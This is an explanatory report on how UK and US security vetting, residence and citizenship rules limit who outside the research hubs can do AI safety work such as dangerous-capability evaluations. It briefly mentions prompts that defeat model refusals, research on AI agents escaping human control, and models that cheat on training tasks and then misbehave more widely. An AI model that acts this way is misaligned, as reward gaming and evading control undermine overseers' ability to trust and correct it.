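# Security vetting as a barrier to AI safety work outside the main research hubs

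## What is security vetting, and which AI safety work requires it?

Security vetting means checking a person's identity, history and ties before giving them sensitive access. Governments have long vetted soldiers, diplomats and weapons scientists, and some employers now vet people who work on AI safety. AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, either through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions, and how to prevent it. Part of the work is mathematics or policy analysis that a person can do from almost anywhere. Another part is dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The people who run these tests may see material that their employers want to keep from nearly everyone else.

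Suppose a computational biologist in São Paulo wants to do such evaluations. She is a Brazilian citizen and has trained protein-design models for years. Her skills fit a post at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's research body for advanced AI risks. AISI's advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, had a deadline of 6 September 2026 and listed hands-on work with biological models, machine-learning engineering and computational biology among the requirements.

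The person appointed must also live in the UK and be willing to work from the London office at least three days a week. They must pass two government vetting checks: Security Check (SC), for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years, and Developed Vetting (DV), which typically requires around ten years' residence. Applicants must state on the form whether they hold British, American, Canadian, Australian or New Zealand citizenship. These countries form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, but the institute doesn't say why it asks, and it says it may be able to offer roles to people of any nationality.

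The AI Security Institute will sponsor her clearance, and according to its *Careers* page it can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas. She would still need the ten years of British residence. The words "normally" and "typically" leave some room for exceptions, but on the ordinary reading, even if she moved to London tomorrow, she would have to wait years for a job she can already do.

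### What the checks protect

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the obvious target for a thief. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's knowledge and try to train away its refusals. Unreleased models are also sensitive, even when testers use them through an interface without access to the weights, because the safeguards may be unfinished and competitors would like to know what the models can do.

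Findings can be as sensitive as the models. The results of a biological or cyber evaluation may show which steps of an attack a model already helps with. An undisclosed weakness in a safeguard, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a model's refusals, is like an unpatched software flaw in that the developer needs to know about it but an attacker could exploit it. Government evaluators may also handle intelligence about what hostile states or terrorist groups are attempting, which is classified whether or not it concerns AI.

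To show that insiders are a real threat, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. The authors argue that AI companies need something closer to government vetting. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers. The paper discloses that they could profit from its recommendations, although vetting is not among the services the disclosure lists. The experts they consulted put less emphasis on vetting than on other measures, ranking enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness among possible security projects and leaving them out of the ten most important.

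A more recent case has intensified the argument over foreign staff. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that US authorities charged a Saudi employee of OpenAI with trying to record audio through a device behind a television in a company conference room. His lawyer called the allegations out of character and noted that the charge concerns a recording statute, not theft of trade secrets or work as a foreign agent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and some Trump administration officials have called the industry's employment of Chinese nationals a security vulnerability. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), however, argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that vetting based on the risk in each case would let American companies protect national security and keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad.

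### Four gates

Four kinds of barrier can prevent a researcher from accessing this material. Different bodies run them under different rules, and a person may pass one and fail another.

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may access classified or similarly protected material. The British government's guidance *National security vetting* sets out several levels. The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) covers criminal records and the files of the Security Service, the domestic intelligence agency. Security Check (SC) clearance adds credit and financial history and allows regular access to SECRET material. Developed Vetting (DV), for frequent access to TOP SECRET material, adds a full review of the applicant's finances, a detailed interview and enquiries with referees.

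United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) is the British government's main provider of security clearances. Its *United Kingdom Security Vetting* guidance requires applicants to have a sponsor, usually the employer's human resources officer or security controller, who confirms that the role requires clearance. An independent researcher therefore cannot get cleared first and look for work afterwards. The clearance also belongs to the sponsoring authority, not the individual. Still, people who already hold SC or DV from an earlier job have an edge, since the institute's biological-models advert lists existing clearance as something strong candidates may have.

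Employers also do their own screening. In British government this is the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), which every civil servant must pass. It covers identity, the right to work in the UK, employment history and unspent criminal convictions (those a person must still declare). People often call BPSS a clearance, as the institute does in its own adverts, but the government states in its guidance that it is not one. Private companies set their own standards. According to Gekker and colleagues, the usual commercial check covers only criminal records and past employment, and it cannot detect troubling contacts with foreign intelligence services or debts that would expose someone to blackmail.

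Some legal limits depend on nationality, whatever the person's record. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident, or protected refugee or asylee. The law firm Buchalter warns in its guide for employers, *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (2026), that ordinary access at work can require a licence even when no information leaves the country. A foreign evaluator who obtains controlled technical information from an unreleased model might therefore be receiving an export, though this is an inference from the rule, not a documented case. In Britain, the AI Security Institute hires almost all nationalities for technical work, but its non-technical staff must meet civil service nationality rules,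 for instance through Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain.

Last, a model provider may verify people who do not work for it. Developers withhold some models or functions from the public and open them to approved users through what this report calls a trusted access programme. Outside researchers who want to test a restricted model need this approval, but verifying them is hard because the provider may know little about them beyond what they submit. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), and it switched both models off for everyone.

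### Three questions behind a check

A security check may assess who a person is, whether anyone can examine their history, and whether they deserve trust. People tend to treat these as one question, which causes much of the confusion about vetting.

Identity proofing establishes only who a person is. An applicant for British clearance may have to produce a passport, a birth certificate or proof of a change of name. Good identity proofing would stop an impostor who applies under a stolen name, but it does not show whether an applicant using their own identity will copy files without permission.

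Vetters' ability to examine an applicant's history depends on the records as much as on the applicant. UKSV may compare an applicant's answers with crime and security databases, credit reference agencies, former supervisors and referees. These sources hold the most information about people who have spent their adult lives in Britain. Residence requirements, which set a minimum period of recent residence in the country, exist so that its authorities have records to check. A newcomer may have what lenders call a thin file, meaning a credit or other official record that is too short or sparse to support a judgement, rather than one that counts against them.

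Assessors then judge whether the applicant can be trusted. For DV, they rely partly on an interview of about three hours, usually by video call, in which an officer asks about loyalty, honesty, money, family, drug use, foreign travel and political views. The officer looks mainly for anything that would let someone bribe or blackmail the applicant. Assessors weigh both favourable and unfavourable information, and embarrassing past conduct generally does not prevent clearance if the applicant is open about it.

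The São Paulo biologist would probably never reach that interview. She would fail because British authorities cannot check enough of her past, even though her identity is easy to prove and no one has found a reason to distrust her. The result for her is the same as if she had been judged a risk, but better access to foreign records could help her, while it would not help someone whom an assessor had examined and found unreliable.

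The four gates also differ in which of these questions they cover. A full clearance covers all of them. Ordinary employer screening establishes identity and a little of a person's history. A provider that verifies outside users can establish identity fairly well but has to take much of the rest on trust. Nationality limits depend on only one fact about identity and exclude people without any inquiry into their history or character.

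### Which work meets which gate

No register lists the vetting required for each kind of AI safety work. The entries in the table below come from job adverts where they exist and are otherwise inferred from the material the work involves.

| Kind of work | Sensitive material | Usual gate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological evaluations at AISI | Evaluation results, unreleased models, sometimes classified systems | SC, with DV required or possible; at least one post for UK nationals only | Job adverts, 2026 |
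| Attacks on AI safeguards at AISI | Undisclosed weaknesses | BPSS; strong preference for people eligible for CTC | Job advert, 2026 |
| Research on model transparency at AISI | Reasoning records from several developers | BPSS; strong preference for people eligible for CTC | Job advert, 2026 |
| Safety research inside an AI company | Model weights, unreleased models, code | The employer's screening; export law where the technology is controlled | Legal and security commentary |
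| Outside testing of restricted models | Models or functions withheld from the public | The provider's verification | Inference |
| Theory, much governance research, experiments on openly released models | Usually none | Normally none | Inference |

Work that sounds more dangerous does not always require a deeper check. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, with a deadline of 30 September 2026, is for researchers who look for new ways to defeat the safeguards of leading models and pass their findings to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and governments. Such findings would interest an attacker, yet the post has no stated requirement for SC or DV. The preference for CTC may have as much to do with the building as with the research, since one purpose of CTC is to allow unescorted entry to sites at risk of terrorist attack. The heavier requirements for chemical and biological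 work probably reflect its links to classified material and the security services.

Whether a researcher needs vetting depends on the employer as well as the task. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert for its Model Transparency team lists experiments on open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. One experiment reproduces a known effect in which a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks goes on to misbehave more widely. An institute employee needs BPSS to do this because all civil servants need it. Somebody in São Paulo or Lagos with enough computing power could run much the same experiment without vetting. That person could not join the team's other line of work, which compares private reasoning traces (the intermediate text that a model produces before it answers) from several companies.

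Much AI safety work requires no security vetting. Work on the mathematical theory of aligned systems needs no secret information. Governance research mostly uses laws, company policies and published evaluations, though a study that relies on classified intelligence would be an exception. Work on open models can also become sensitive partway through, for example if an experiment uncovers a practical route to a biological weapon. No vetting check would then control access, because the researcher already has the model. The later section on the field's size and geography covers how its jobs divide between vetted and unvetted work.

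### Hubs, and foreigners who live in them

In this report, a research hub is a place where AI safety employers and researchers cluster, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Living in one makes several of these checks easier because a resident can come to the office, build up local records and years of residence, and meet the employers who can sponsor a clearance.

However, residence does not change nationality. The AI Security Institute's *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* advert is for a reserved post, open only to UK nationals, including dual nationals. The job involves building the team's access to secure computing across classification systems. A French engineer without UK nationality cannot apply, even after fifteen years in the UK, though they could meet the usual residence requirement for DV.

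The June 2026 order against Anthropic went further by covering foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). While it was in force, the order barred a foreign safety researcher at the company's San Francisco headquarters from the two models, just as it barred a researcher in São Paulo. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, about two and a half weeks after imposing them.

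Distance from a hub can also matter less than it seems. A British citizen who has always lived in Darlington is far from London's research community but has the nationality and residence history that most of the institute's checks call for. The institute also lists Darlington among the places where some staff may be able to work.

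## Who is eligible for a government security clearance?

British and American officials can rule an applicant out before anyone looks into their finances or character. In Britain this usually depends on how long the applicant has lived in the country, and in the United States it depends on citizenship. A foreigner who has lived in London for ten years may therefore qualify for Developed Vetting, but one who has lived in San Francisco for just as long cannot get an American clearance without first becoming a citizen.

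### Nationality and residence in Britain

In the UK, nationality requirements mostly depend on the job rather than the clearance. The Civil Service Nationality Rules limit who can become a civil servant and don't apply to anyone else, according to the *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024), which sets out the official rules for BPSS. A contractor on the same project as a civil servant needs permission to work in the UK and must pass BPSS, but doesn't have to meet the civil service nationality rules.

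The AI Security Institute applies these rules to non-technical roles but not to technical ones. For a non-technical role, an Indian policy analyst qualifies by nationality because India belongs to the Commonwealth, while a Brazilian analyst would need indefinite leave to remain, EU settled status or another accepted basis for eligibility.

Officials can still consider an applicant's nationality during vetting, as one factor among many in assessing the individual. The government's *Vetting explained* says they may need to understand the applicant's nationality and any residence or connections overseas, especially in countries with which the UK has more difficult relations.

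Residence requirements are separate, and they apply to British citizens too. In July 2025 an MP asked how they affected British nationals who had spent time abroad and wanted to join the civil service. The Cabinet Office minister Abena Oppong-Asare (2025) replied in *Civil Servants* that people must have lived in the UK long enough for meaningful checks, and that the period depends on the level of clearance. She mentioned no exemption for citizens, and said the recommended period for a CTC was the three years before the application.

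### What each British check requires

BPSS has no fixed residence requirement. The employer carries out the check after making a provisional offer and must verify at least three years of the person's history. If the person has spent six months or more abroad in the last three years, the employer must ask for further evidence. Under the *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard*, this can be proof of residence abroad, a reference from a foreign employer or university, or a foreign police certificate.

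When these checks are incomplete, the employer can accept the risk and hire the person anyway, and the rules give limited UK residence as an example. Employers cannot waive the requirement that the person have the right to work. A newcomer with a visa and good paperwork can therefore pass BPSS soon after arriving. That allows access to information marked OFFICIAL, the lowest British classification, and in exceptional cases to SECRET material under supervision.

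The number of years of residence required for CTC, SC and DV is hard to establish. The government's *National security vetting* guidance describes the access and checks that go with each level but gives no residence period, although the AI Security Institute's adverts refer applicants to it for more detail on eligibility. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), the policy behind the system, gives only a range of three to ten years, depending on the level. Applicants have to rely on individual employers for anything more exact.

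The department responsible for a post also chooses which check the post requires. It can ask for SC even if the person will not handle SECRET documents, for example because they could do comparable damage in another way or could not make reasonable career progress without clearance. Two researchers with similar daily tasks may therefore need different checks.

### What the AI Security Institute's adverts ask for

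The AI Security Institute's own figures vary. In March 2026 it was recruiting people to study how AI agents could escape human control (*Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*). Over the summer it advertised for a research manager (*Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, 2026) and an engineer to protect its systems (*Frontier Research Engineer, Security*). Its cyber team also invites general applications (*Expression of Interest*). The table compares these listings with the biological-models post discussed earlier and the institute's careers page.

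| Post or page | Date | Status of the check | UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI risk modelling | Deadline 8 March 2026 | SC eligibility preferred; DV possible | SC: 2 years; DV: around 5 |
| Chem-bio programme manager | Posted 19 June 2026 | SC a condition; DV possible | SC: 5 years; DV: around 10 |
| Security engineer | Deadline 19 July 2026 | SC a condition | SC: 5 years |
| Biological-models scientist | Deadline 6 September 2026 | SC and DV both conditions | SC: 5 years; DV: around 10 |
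| Cyber team, general applications | November 2026 | BPSS a condition; CTC eligibility strongly preferred | No period given |
| Careers page | November 2026 | Varies by role | CTC and SC: 2 or more years; DV: 10 or more |

The institute may have tightened its rules between March and June, but the advertised jobs are in different teams, and its careers page still listed the two-year figure for SC in November. The page may be out of date, or different teams may use different figures. On the same page, the institute advises applicants to check each job advert.

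Whether the institute requires SC or only prefers candidates who are eligible for it probably matters more than the number of years. If it's only a preference, the institute can still appoint someone who has just arrived in Britain, whereas a requirement rules out anyone who doesn't get SC, however good they are.

The institute ends many of its job adverts with the same standard text, which makes BPSS compulsory and gives a strong preference to people eligible for CTC. The security engineer advert includes this text even though it requires SC further up, so anyone who read only the end would underestimate the clearance needed.

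### How firm are the British figures?

The institute's figure for SC is two years, while Oppong-Asare gave three years for CTC, which is a shallower check. It would make little sense for the law to set a longer minimum for the shallower check, so these figures are better understood as estimates of how long somebody must live in Britain before officials can find out enough about them.

According to the Cabinet Office, a lack of UK residence is "not necessarily a bar" to clearance, and decision-makers must consider which checks are possible and what information they have. The department that needs the clearance decides case by case whether to make an exception. This policy dates from May 2018, but the 2024 BPSS rules on hiring people with little UK residence are similar. Neither document shows how often departments make exceptions, so an applicant cannot tell whether asking for one is realistic.

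Officials can also grant a clearance with restrictions, or one with an interim review of any identified risk after about 18 months to two years, according to the government's guidance for SC applicants, *SC* (2024). A department could plausibly use either option for a candidate with a short British record, though the guidance does not mention such cases.

Employees and contractors who are refused clearance can appeal within the organisation and then to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel. However, UKSV states that an applicant without a job offer has no right of appeal, and national security or confidentiality may prevent officials from explaining a refusal. Someone who suspects discrimination can still go to an employment tribunal.

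### The American citizenship rule

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) contains the main American rules. To see classified information, a person must pass an agency's background investigation, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", meaning that they require the particular information for authorised government work. Under the order, only US citizens can be eligible for access, according to *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*, a guide from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers.

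The order counts contractors, consultants and recipients of government grants as employees. It therefore covers both a safety researcher at an AI company who needs classified information for a government contract and a university scientist whose grant involves such information.

Permanent residents cannot hold a US security clearance, however long they have lived in the country, even though US export law treats them much like citizens. A French engineer with a green card, for example, can receive controlled technology at work without a deemed-export licence.

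The order makes a narrow exception for non-citizens with special expertise. An agency may give them limited access to classified information for a specific programme, project, contract or grant if there are compelling reasons connected with the agency's mission. For contractors, this access takes the form of a Limited Access Authorization. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles these applications, and its *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* explains the authorization in detail.

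A Limited Access Authorization, which is not a clearance, covers one programme or project, goes no higher than Secret, and ends when that work ends. The holder may not see information that another government has given to the United States unless that government agrees in writing. A biologist with one could help with one classified evaluation but would need a new authorisation for the next.

Before the investigation begins, the employer must get either an official decision that the information can go to the foreign employee or an export licence approved by the State Department. It also needs an endorsement from the government official responsible for the contract and an approved technology control plan, which sets out who may reach controlled technology and under what safeguards. DCSA then asks for a Tier 5 investigation, although Secret is the highest access the person can receive. Someone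 who has lived outside the United States in the past ten years may have to complete separate forms for each country.

Even then, the employer generally has to show that it cannot find a suitable American. According to ATO Pathways, a site that reproduces a Defense Department checklist, the authorisation is limited to rare cases in which someone has an unusual skill that the department urgently needs and no "cleared or clearable" citizen is available. The word "clearable" makes this test much harder to meet because it includes Americans who have never held a clearance but could get one. Expertise in AI and biology is scarce, but an employer would still have to show that no eligible citizen could do the particular job.

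The person also cannot do the classified work from home in another country. DCSA prohibits companies from assigning foreign employees outside the United States to programmes that involve access to classified information.

### CAISI and other American posts

The closest American counterpart to the AI Security Institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST has advertised for cyber specialists to evaluate how well AI models can carry out attacks, in close contact with AI developers and the national security community. It has also sought someone to run national-security evaluations of biological AI models, which is close to the work the São Paulo biologist wants to do.

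A third opening was for researchers who test AI agents for weaknesses, such as vulnerability to attacks that take control of them. Jobright's copy of the NIST listing, *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security*, marks the job as open only to US citizens and unavailable to people on H-1B visas, the usual temporary visa for skilled foreign workers. The job site's label is weaker evidence than NIST's own conditions would be, and it doesn't establish who can get a clearance. Some CAISI work might not require one, but the cyber team's links to the national security community suggest that at least some of its staff need a clearance.

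In its agent-security notice, NIST uses a fast hiring procedure for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, and it uses the same procedure for the cyber and biological posts. If all three require citizenship, the government is turning away foreign specialists in fields where it says it cannot find enough people.

People can also work with CAISI without being federal employees. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profit organisations. NIST also brings in university staff for its wider AI evaluation programmes. One such post, George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2026), requires eligibility for a Commerce Department background check to enter the building. This is a lesser requirement than eligibility for a security clearance. Under the American order, which treats the two separately,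 agencies may not request a clearance just to let somebody move around a site if they can reasonably keep classified information out of that person's reach. In Britain, by contrast, people may need CTC, a national security clearance, to enter a building.

### How long does a decision take?

The Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA, 2026) publishes unusually clear figures, giving the median time in business days for cases completed over the previous year. Its four main clearance levels run from Baseline to Positive Vetting, the most demanding.

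| Business days | Baseline | Negative Vetting 1 | Negative Vetting 2 | Positive Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2025–26 financial year | 19 | 53 | 75 | 116 |
| Median, year to 26 November 2026 | 21 | 70 | 105 | 184 |
| Target | 20 | 70 | 100 | 180 |

The latest median time for Positive Vetting is about 37 working weeks, or more than eight months. Clearances at every level took longer than in the 2025–26 financial year. AGSVA can speed up some cases, and its priority Positive Vetting cases took a median of 84 business days. An employer that qualified for the faster service could get a researcher cleared months sooner.

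The British government discloses less about how long vetting takes. When an MP asked what share of DV cases finished within 95 days, the minister Dan Jarvis (2025), in *Government Departments*, answered only that UKSV was meeting its targets. He gave much the same reply two weeks later when asked about CTC and SC cases finishing within 25 days. In April 2026 another MP asked for the longest recent wait, and Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, declined to release such detailed data. He added that the time depends on the level of clearance and the complexity of the person's background. People who have lived in several countries are therefore likely to wait longer.

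Performance seems to have improved. In January 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported a pattern of missed targets. Its *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* warned that delays could stop departments from making progress on their work, including on national security. In November 2025, Jarvis told Parliament that UKSV was now stable and meeting its targets for CTC, SC and DV. Without the underlying figures, outsiders cannot check how long a typical applicant waits.

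The wait for clearance affects the applicant as well as the employer. UKSV advises people not to leave their current job until they have both a clearance and a start date, and it cannot give them an exact timescale. Someone on a short academic contract may have to take other work while they wait, and someone abroad cannot easily plan a move. The employer has to hold the post open or find tasks the person can do without clearance.

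The 2018 British policy lets departments appoint people conditionally while vetting continues, subject to a risk assessment. But in the United States, the Defense Department checklist on ATO Pathways allows no interim access for a foreigner who is waiting for a Limited Access Authorization.

### Three equally skilled applicants

Suppose three equally good computational biologists apply for the same job in Britain. Hannah is a British citizen who has always lived there. Tom is also British, but came home last month after six years in Singapore. The third is the biologist in São Paulo, who has never lived in Britain. In the American version, Hannah and Tom are US citizens with equivalent histories, and the job requires a clearance.

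| Rule | Hannah: lifelong resident | Tom: back after six years | São Paulo biologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | Ordinary checks | Ordinary checks plus evidence from Singapore | Work visa plus evidence from Brazil |
| SC, five-year figure | Eligible now | In about five years | About five years after moving |
| DV, ten-year figure | Eligible now | In up to ten years | About ten years after moving |
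| US clearance | Eligible now | Eligible now | Not eligible |
| US limited authorisation | Not needed | Not needed | Only if no suitable citizen is available |

Hannah can apply for any of the British checks. She may still fail one because of debts or a criminal record, but officials will at least look at her case.

Tom's passport helps him less than he might expect, because under the wording that applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years, only one month of his residence counts. If the institute used its two-year figure for SC instead, he would wait about two years. His wait for DV is harder to work out because it is unclear from the adverts whether the residence must be continuous. If officials counted the years before he left, he might qualify much sooner than the wait shown in the table.

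The São Paulo biologist is in nearly the same position as Tom once she has a job and a visa. Both have almost no recent British residence, and her nationality does not usually rule her out of a technical post at the institute. However, only Tom is eligible for reserved posts. He can also spend the waiting years in any job he likes, whereas she needs a visa to live in Britain at all.

She could begin in a technical post at the AI Security Institute that requires only BPSS. It invites people of any nationality with ideas for controlling future AI agents to apply for such posts, though it strongly prefers those eligible for CTC. After two years there she would meet the usual minimum period for SC given on the careers page, and after five the period given in the summer adverts. This route follows from the published rules, but it would take years and begin with work outside her speciality.

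In the United States, Tom is eligible, as Hannah is. His citizenship qualifies him from the day he arrives, though investigators would still have to look into his time in Singapore. The São Paulo biologist cannot get a clearance unless she becomes a citizen, however long she stays. Her only alternative is a Limited Access Authorization, which requires her employer to claim that no suitable American is available. The employer could not truthfully claim this, because Hannah and Tom are equally skilled citizens who could probably get a clearance.

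## Why do background checks work poorly for people who have lived abroad?

Hannah has lived in Britain all her life, so investigators can search the records that police forces, lenders, employers and the tax office have made on her since she was a teenager. Similar records exist for the São Paulo biologist, but they are in Brazil and mostly in Portuguese, and the organisations that hold them rarely have to answer a British official.

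A background check can find adverse evidence, such as a fraud conviction that the applicant hid, or it can fail to get an answer to a reasonable question. Officials may hold the missing answer against the applicant, even though it gives them no information about her conduct. The *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard* lists undeclared convictions and false claims on a CV as possible reasons for an employer to be concerned, but also unexplained gaps in employment and a lack of supporting paperwork. It puts "unresponsive" references in the same entry as negative and false ones. If a former supervisor in Brazil ignores an email from a British human resources office, his silence may therefore count against the applicant, even if he thinks highly of her.

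### The questionnaire and work history

British and American investigations follow much the same order. The research organisation RAND's toolkit for American applicants lists up to six steps, from a conditional job offer and a questionnaire, through an initial screening, to the full investigation and the decision.

Investigators use the applicant's questionnaire to decide where to look. UKSV asks applicants for their nationality in every year since birth and for their employment over the past five years for CTC and SC, or ten for DV. Depending on the level, it may also ask for details of parents, partners, partners' parents, siblings and anyone who shares the applicant's home. Applicants who cannot supply something can tick a box and explain why, and UKSV tells them not to put themselves at risk to get it. A refugee who has lost touch with her family can therefore still submit the form, but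 UKSV may ask further questions, which it warns will make the application take longer.

Somebody outside Britain has to confirm each foreign job or address. Hannah can prove where she has worked by sending an employer a PDF of her tax record, which the BPSS rules accept, but the biologist has to rely on references from her Brazilian employers.

Private employers may be stricter about gaps than the government. The BPSS rules recommend evidence for gaps of six months or more. The British screening standard BS 7858 allows no unverified gap longer than 31 days, according to the National Protective Security Authority's guide *Employment Screening* (2023). Under that standard, a summer between a doctorate in São Paulo and a first job would need some proof.

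### Police and security records

The three bodies that issue criminal record certificates in the UK (the Disclosure and Barring Service, Disclosure Scotland and AccessNI) cannot access overseas criminal records. A clean British certificate is therefore useful evidence about Hannah but almost no evidence about someone who moved to the UK last month. If the British check gives too little evidence because the person has lived abroad, the BPSS rules require the employer to obtain a foreign police check.

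According to the Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)*, SC covers overseas records "where appropriate", but the force does not explain when that is.

A foreign police certificate gives investigators only part of the information they want. Under their published rules, Kent Police may relax the minimum residence period for recruits if they can check with both local police and national security bodies abroad. Those checks must be equivalent to British ones and must cover the applicant's family and associates. Few governments seem likely to answer such questions for an English police force, and the concession does not apply to national security vetting.

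Kent Police say the residence rule exists because British police cannot make the necessary enquiries overseas. Applicants therefore need a "checkable history" in the UK, since national police guidance from 2011 bars forces from appointing people they cannot vet.

The force says it counts only residence immediately before the application, both for national security vetting and for its own. If the AI Security Institute interprets the rule the same way, Tom's British childhood won't help him, and he would normally have to wait the full ten years for DV.

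Some time overseas still counts as residence in Britain. Kent Police treat soldiers and government staff on foreign postings as UK residents. A soldier's husband can also count as a resident if he lives on the base, but not if the couple rent a flat in town. British citizens who have been away for up to a year may also qualify if references support their account of that time. The Home Office introduced this concession because it worried that forces would have to turn away young people for years after a gap year.

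Most of these exceptions make sense if the concern is missing evidence, since the armed forces keep records on their people and a year is a short gap. But Kent Police's wording limits the gap-year exception to UK citizens, even though a French resident of Kent who took the same trip would leave the same gap in the records.

### What a credit check can find

Investigators look at money because debt gives people a reason to sell secrets, and sudden wealth may mean that they already have. American officials follow the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD-4, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued as a common standard for clearance decisions. Under Guideline F, unpaid debts cast doubt on a person's self-control, and someone who is financially overextended is at greater risk of having to raise money illegally. Wealth beyond a person's known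 income is also a concern because it may come from crime, including espionage.

UKSV checks whether a household's finances are manageable and whether a hostile party could exploit any weakness in them, so it asks about a live-in partner's finances even if the couple keep their money separate. The Ministry of Defence Police accept, however, that most people manage debts, and American officials can excuse money trouble that followed a job loss, a medical emergency or identity theft if the person handled it responsibly.

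A credit file is mainly useful for checking debt, because it shows what someone has borrowed and whether they repaid it. It does not normally show savings and would be unlikely to show a secret payment from a foreign government.

Credit files rarely cross borders because credit reference agencies build them from what lenders and courts in one country report. Even an agency that operates in several countries generally keeps separate national files, under different privacy laws and with different ways of matching a record to a person.

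UKSV's questions about money have similar limits. It asks about default notices, which apply only to debts under the Consumer Credit Act, and about county court judgments, which applicants can find on their British credit file. If the biologist had stopped repaying a bank loan in Brazil, she might have no default notice or judgment to report. The questions also wouldn't reveal fifteen years of prompt repayments there.

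An applicant who moves to London from abroad would arrive with no British credit file. She would build one slowly by opening a bank account, registering an address and borrowing small sums, though lenders are wary of people who have never borrowed. Until then, an investigator reading her thin file could not tell whether she is careful with money or has left debts behind. The government's *SC* guidance lists a credit reference check but gives no minimum length for the file, so a newcomer cannot be sure how much a thin one will matter.

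### Referees and the interview

UKSV asks for at least three character referees who have known the applicant for ten years or more. At least one should be a friend of about the same age who is in touch monthly and sees the applicant outside work. UKSV prefers British citizens but does not require them. Two years after moving to London, the biologist could name old friends in Brazil or new friends in Britain, but hardly anyone who meets both the ten-year rule and the preference for British citizens. Tom has known his British friends long enough, but they may know little about his six years in Singapore.

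Investigators can telephone a referee in another country, but they may find it harder to judge who that person is or to find someone else nearby who can confirm the referee's account.

Of the vetting steps, the interview depends least on where the applicant has lived, because she can explain her own history. Interviews are a regular part of DV, but the government mentions them only as a possible follow-up for SC. An SC applicant with a sparse record may therefore get less chance to explain it than a DV applicant. In either case, the investigator has to decide how much to rely on her word.

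### Foreign relatives, passports and travel

Family abroad can raise a separate concern, even when the applicant's own record is complete. UKSV asks about parents, including those who have died, because they may have shaped the applicant's views or left them with obligations. Foreign links do not in themselves prevent clearance, but an interviewer may want to know whether the applicant's ties to a country could cause a conflict of interest, or whether someone could put pressure on them through relatives there.

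SEAD-4 is more detailed, and it applies to American citizens who have foreign ties. Under Guideline B, on foreign influence, contact with a relative, friend or colleague abroad is a concern if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. Substantial property or business in another country is also a concern. Officials should consider which country is involved, including whether it is known to target Americans for secrets. They may be reassured if the contact is rare and casual, or if the applicant has such deep ties to the United States that they would put its interests first.

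Dual citizenship matters less than it used to. The 2017 guidelines made only one major change, to the rules on foreign preference in Guideline C, according to ClearanceJobs (2017). Holding dual citizenship or using the rights that come with it no longer disqualifies anyone by itself, unless it conflicts with American interests or the person tries to hide it. Officials may still question a dual citizen who enters or leaves the United States on the other passport, or anyone whose conduct abroad could expose them to blackmail.

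An applicant can sometimes overcome these concerns. In June 2017 the Department of Defense (2017) formally notified an applicant of its concerns about their ties to Afghanistan. The applicant asked for a hearing, and the official who heard the case granted them access to sensitive information. One case cannot show how often such challenges succeed.

Missing evidence is also a problem when the concern is foreign ties. An applicant can answer a concern under Guideline B by showing that a relative's position and activities make a conflict of loyalties unlikely. An American citizen with a sister in São Paulo may need to show what the sister does for a living and who employs her, and most of the proof will be in Brazil.

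### The decision

American officials must look at a "sufficient period" of the applicant's life and positively conclude that the person is an acceptable risk. SEAD-4 requires them to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. An empty record gives them little basis for that conclusion, so missing evidence can lead to a refusal even if nobody has found anything wrong.

Officials do have some flexibility. SEAD-4 lets them grant eligibility as an exception when a case falls short of the usual investigative standards. ODNI and OPM's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* let an agency allow someone to start work once the most productive record checks are complete. The agency can make its final decision only after the whole investigation, so a slow reply from abroad could leave an employee waiting for that decision after starting work.

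Investigators have good reason to be cautious when evidence is missing. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 applicants have something serious to hide, whether they have lived in Britain or abroad. If British records reveal 16 of the 20 among lifelong residents, 4 remain among the 984 people with clean results, or about 0.4 per cent. If the same records reveal only 1 of the 20 among newcomers, 19 remain among 999, or 1.9 per cent. Newcomers in this made-up example are just as honest as lifelong residents, but those with clean results are nearly five times as likely to be hiding something. An investigator therefore can't treat the two clean results as equal.

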